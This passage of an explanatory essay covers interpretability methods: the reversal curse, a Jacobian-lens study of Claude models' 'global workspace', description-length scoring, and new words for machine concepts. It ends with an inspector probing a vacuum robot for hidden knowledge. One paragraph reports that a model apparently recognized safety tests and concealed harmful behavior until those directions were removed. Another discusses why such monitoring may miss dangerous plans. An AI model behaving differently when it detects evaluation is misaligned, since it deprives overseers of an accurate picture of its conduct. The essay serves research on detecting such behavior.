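Networks can use some information in only one direction. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. They called this the reversal curse. They also fine-tuned smaller models on invented facts of the form "A is B". When asked about B, the models were no more likely to name A than a random person. A list of celebrities and their parents contains the same information whichever column comes first, so the number of bits can't explain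 the difference.

The reversal curse depends on how a model learns. Models that have it can still reverse a statement when it is in the prompt. In 2024, Olga Golovneva and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by also training models on reversed text. LLaDA, a 2025 language model that fills in missing words instead of always writing from left to right, could supply the previous line of a poem nearly as well as the next one. An ordinary left-to-right model can still have the problem with a fact that its training data states in only one order, though a large training set states many famous facts both ways.

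A probe's result therefore depends on what the network is processing at the time. An inspector who shows it only the parent's name may find no trace of the celebrity and wrongly conclude that the network hasn't learned the connection.

### The words a model is ready to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between holding and using information within a single network. They studied Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Their inspiration was a neuroscience theory that most of the brain's work happens in specialized processes, and that people become conscious of information when it enters a shared "global workspace" that many of these processes can read. The researchers looked for something similar in language models, without claiming that the models have experiences.

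Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in a layer's activations affects what the model says now or later. If h_ℓ,t is the list of activations at layer ℓ and word position t, they calculate

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ],

averaging over 1,000 texts and all positions t′ from t onward. Combining this with the model's last step, which turns activations into scores for possible words, gives each word a direction at each layer. The average over many contexts is meant to find what the model is ready to say if the occasion arises. They call the patterns that combine a small number of these directions, usually at most 25, the J-space.

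In one example, the model must give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens detects it in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

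They then found a direction for each unspoken concept without using the lens, by averaging the activations for many prompts that implied it. Only about 10% to 15% of this direction, measured by variance, lay in the J-space. Swapping just that part changed the answer as expected in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the much larger remainder worked 28% of the time, and only 6% of the time when the researchers held the concept's J-space part fixed. **Most of what a probe reads about a concept may therefore be something the model doesn't reason with.**

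Information outside the J-space can still affect behavior. Claude can break lines of text at about the right width, which requires it to keep track of the number of characters. While it did this in 11 test passages, the lens found almost no numbers, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not change where the lines ended. But when the researchers asked Claude for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the J-space, and in one passage the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S".

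Under the working definition, the count is always actionable for breaking lines, and it becomes actionable for a much wider range of tasks once it enters the J-space. Even then it may not work for every task, since replacing one country, month, animal or number with another in the J-space produced the expected answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the swap was twice as strong. Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at each position brought performance on multi-step reasoning close to zero when done over a wide range of layers. It had almost no effect on multiple-choice questions or judgments about whether a text was positive or negative. Performance on mathematics problems fell less when the model could write out its steps.

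The J-space also contained things the model did not say. In some safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared there, which suggests that the model recognized the test. Removing the directions for these words sometimes revealed harmful behavior that the model had otherwise concealed. This is close to what Flint hoped for, since such information would be hard to discover from the model's answers alone.

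The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, called the work a landmark in an invited commentary with colleagues, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They also mention earlier research in which a model's explanation of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it had added them. So a model's reports can be wrong even when it has no reason to lie. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, he agrees that the method finds something significant, but warns that it is easy to read too much into explanations made after the results are known.

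Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that watching the J-space is enough to detect dangerous plans. The standard lens covers only concepts that are a single item in the model's vocabulary, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words. It also doesn't show how concepts fit together, so "dog", "man" and "bites" could all appear without showing who bites whom. And a harmful habit could become automatic through training, as counting characters has, and never appear in the J-space.

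### Scoring an explanation by its length

The lens gives a list of words, while other methods try to explain all of a network's activations or parameters. Many explanations are usually possible, and some researchers choose between them by description length.

In 2024, Kola Ayonrinde, Michael Pearce and Lee Sharkey applied this idea to sparse autoencoders, whose features can differ from run to run. Activating fewer features doesn't always shorten a description, because picking each feature from a larger dictionary takes more bits.

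Suppose two dictionaries reconstruct a network's activations equally well. A simple code names each active feature and uses 8 more bits for its strength:

| | Smaller dictionary | Larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the dictionary | 16,384 | 1,048,576 |
| Active features per input | 40 | 32 |
| Bits to name a feature and give its strength | 14 + 8 | 20 + 8 |
| Bits per input | 880 | 896 |

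The larger dictionary is sparser, but its descriptions are slightly longer. The dictionary itself also has to be written down. If the layer has 4,096 neurons and each number takes 8 bits, the smaller dictionary takes about 0.5 billion bits and the larger one 34 billion. Spread over a billion inputs, that adds about half a bit and 34 bits per input, respectively.

A network's activations show what it represents, while its parameters determine what it does with that information. In 2025, Dan Braun and colleagues introduced a method that splits a network's parameters into components that add up to the original network. To keep the description of the network's mechanisms as short as possible, the method looks for simple components and tries to use as few of them as possible for any one input. It found the correct components in several small networks whose workings the researchers already knew.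 These results do not establish that it works on the much more complex network in a commercial robot.

Scores like these can rule out some wasteful explanations, but they don't guarantee that a person will understand the terms. A description that uses only 12 components is short if a computer already stores those components, but a person inspecting the network still has to find out what each one does.

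### Words for the machine's concepts

Some of those components may have no name in any human language. In a 2025 position paper, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argue that people and machines divide up the world differently, so people need new words to talk with machines about their concepts. A good new word should be general enough to use in many situations but precise enough to be informative. AlphaZero's chess concepts, which grandmasters could learn from examples but nobody could fully describe in words, are obvious candidates for new words.

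Hewitt and colleagues added such a word to a language model by creating a new vocabulary item and training only the numbers that represent it. One word let them control the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied. In both examples, people chose the concept and taught it to the model. It is harder to give people a word for a concept the model already has. Researchers later found "machine-only synonyms", existing words that affected a model much as a new word did but seemed unrelated in meaning to people.

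The method of Michael and colleagues is an early attempt to find a model's own categories. They trained a probe only to decide whether a phrase named an entity, such as a person, a date or an organization, and never told it which kind. The probe had 32 internal categories and calculated

P(entity|x) = σ( log Σᵢ e^(Wᵢ·x) ),

where x is the model's representation of the phrase, Wᵢ is the direction for category i, and σ converts the result into a probability. They added terms to the training objective that encouraged the probe to use many categories and to put each phrase clearly into one of them.

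The probe found a clear category for people in ELMo. In BERT, another early language model, it grouped people with countries and nationalities but separated out dates and organizations. In both models, it grouped numbers up to about seven with words like "third", apart from larger numbers. English has no common word for the group containing small numbers and words like "third", but a person can learn the category from one sentence.

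Allowing new words makes the proposal easier to defend because descriptions are no longer limited to concepts people already have. But if an inspector could invent a word for anything, all knowledge would become succinct, so he has to count how hard each word is to learn. He could measure this with Voita and Titov's method by replacing the probe with a person, who sees a few labeled examples and then predicts the rest. A word would count as short if the person could use it correctly after ten examples, but not if every case needed a separate explanation.

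### Inspecting the vacuum

Suppose the inspector now applies the three tests to the vacuum. He already has recordings of its activations and knows when the owner was at home.

| Test | What a positive result would show | How it could mislead him |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can read whether the owner is home | The activations contain the information | The probe may have worked it out from stored images |
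| A simple probe can read it from little data | The information is easy to extract | The vacuum may never use it |
| Changing it from "home" to "away" makes the vacuum start cleaning | The information affects when the vacuum cleans | A flexible map may have written the answer into the network |

To reduce the risk of false alarms, he should repeat the probe tests with random labels and with an untrained network. He should choose a simple map for the intervention in advance and test it on new days and people. He should also check that the vacuum behaves as it does when the owner is away, because damaging a network at random can change its behavior too.

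A negative result is harder to interpret. A linear probe can miss information that the network stores in a nonlinear form, and changing one copy of a fact may have no effect if the network has another. The inspector also tests only the properties he thinks of. If the vacuum has learned that the owner is easier to persuade when tired, a probe for "home" or "away" won't find this. He could search for the categories the vacuum uses, but he would still have to recognize that this one matters.

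The Jacobian lens wouldn't help directly, because it looks for words a network is ready to say, and the vacuum never speaks. One could instead measure how activations affect the vacuum's later movements. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the kind of output a system produces may shape its workspace, but their experiments were on language models, so it isn't clear that a vacuum would have a workspace at all.

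The most serious gap is dormant knowledge, which was Flint's original concern. The vacuum might have an accurate model of human psychology that has no effect on how it cleans floors, so changing the model would not change the cleaning. To find out whether the model is actionable, the inspector has to give the vacuum a task for which the model would be useful. He could take two copies of the network, remove the suspected model from one, and reward both for getting people to leave a room in a simulated house. He would then compare how quickly they learn.

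If the intact copy learns much faster, the inspector has good evidence that the knowledge is actionable for that task. If it doesn't, the training method may be the problem, as ordinary fine-tuning seems to have been for the network that predicted planetary orbits. He should therefore try several training methods before deciding that the vacuum is safe to leave with its owner.
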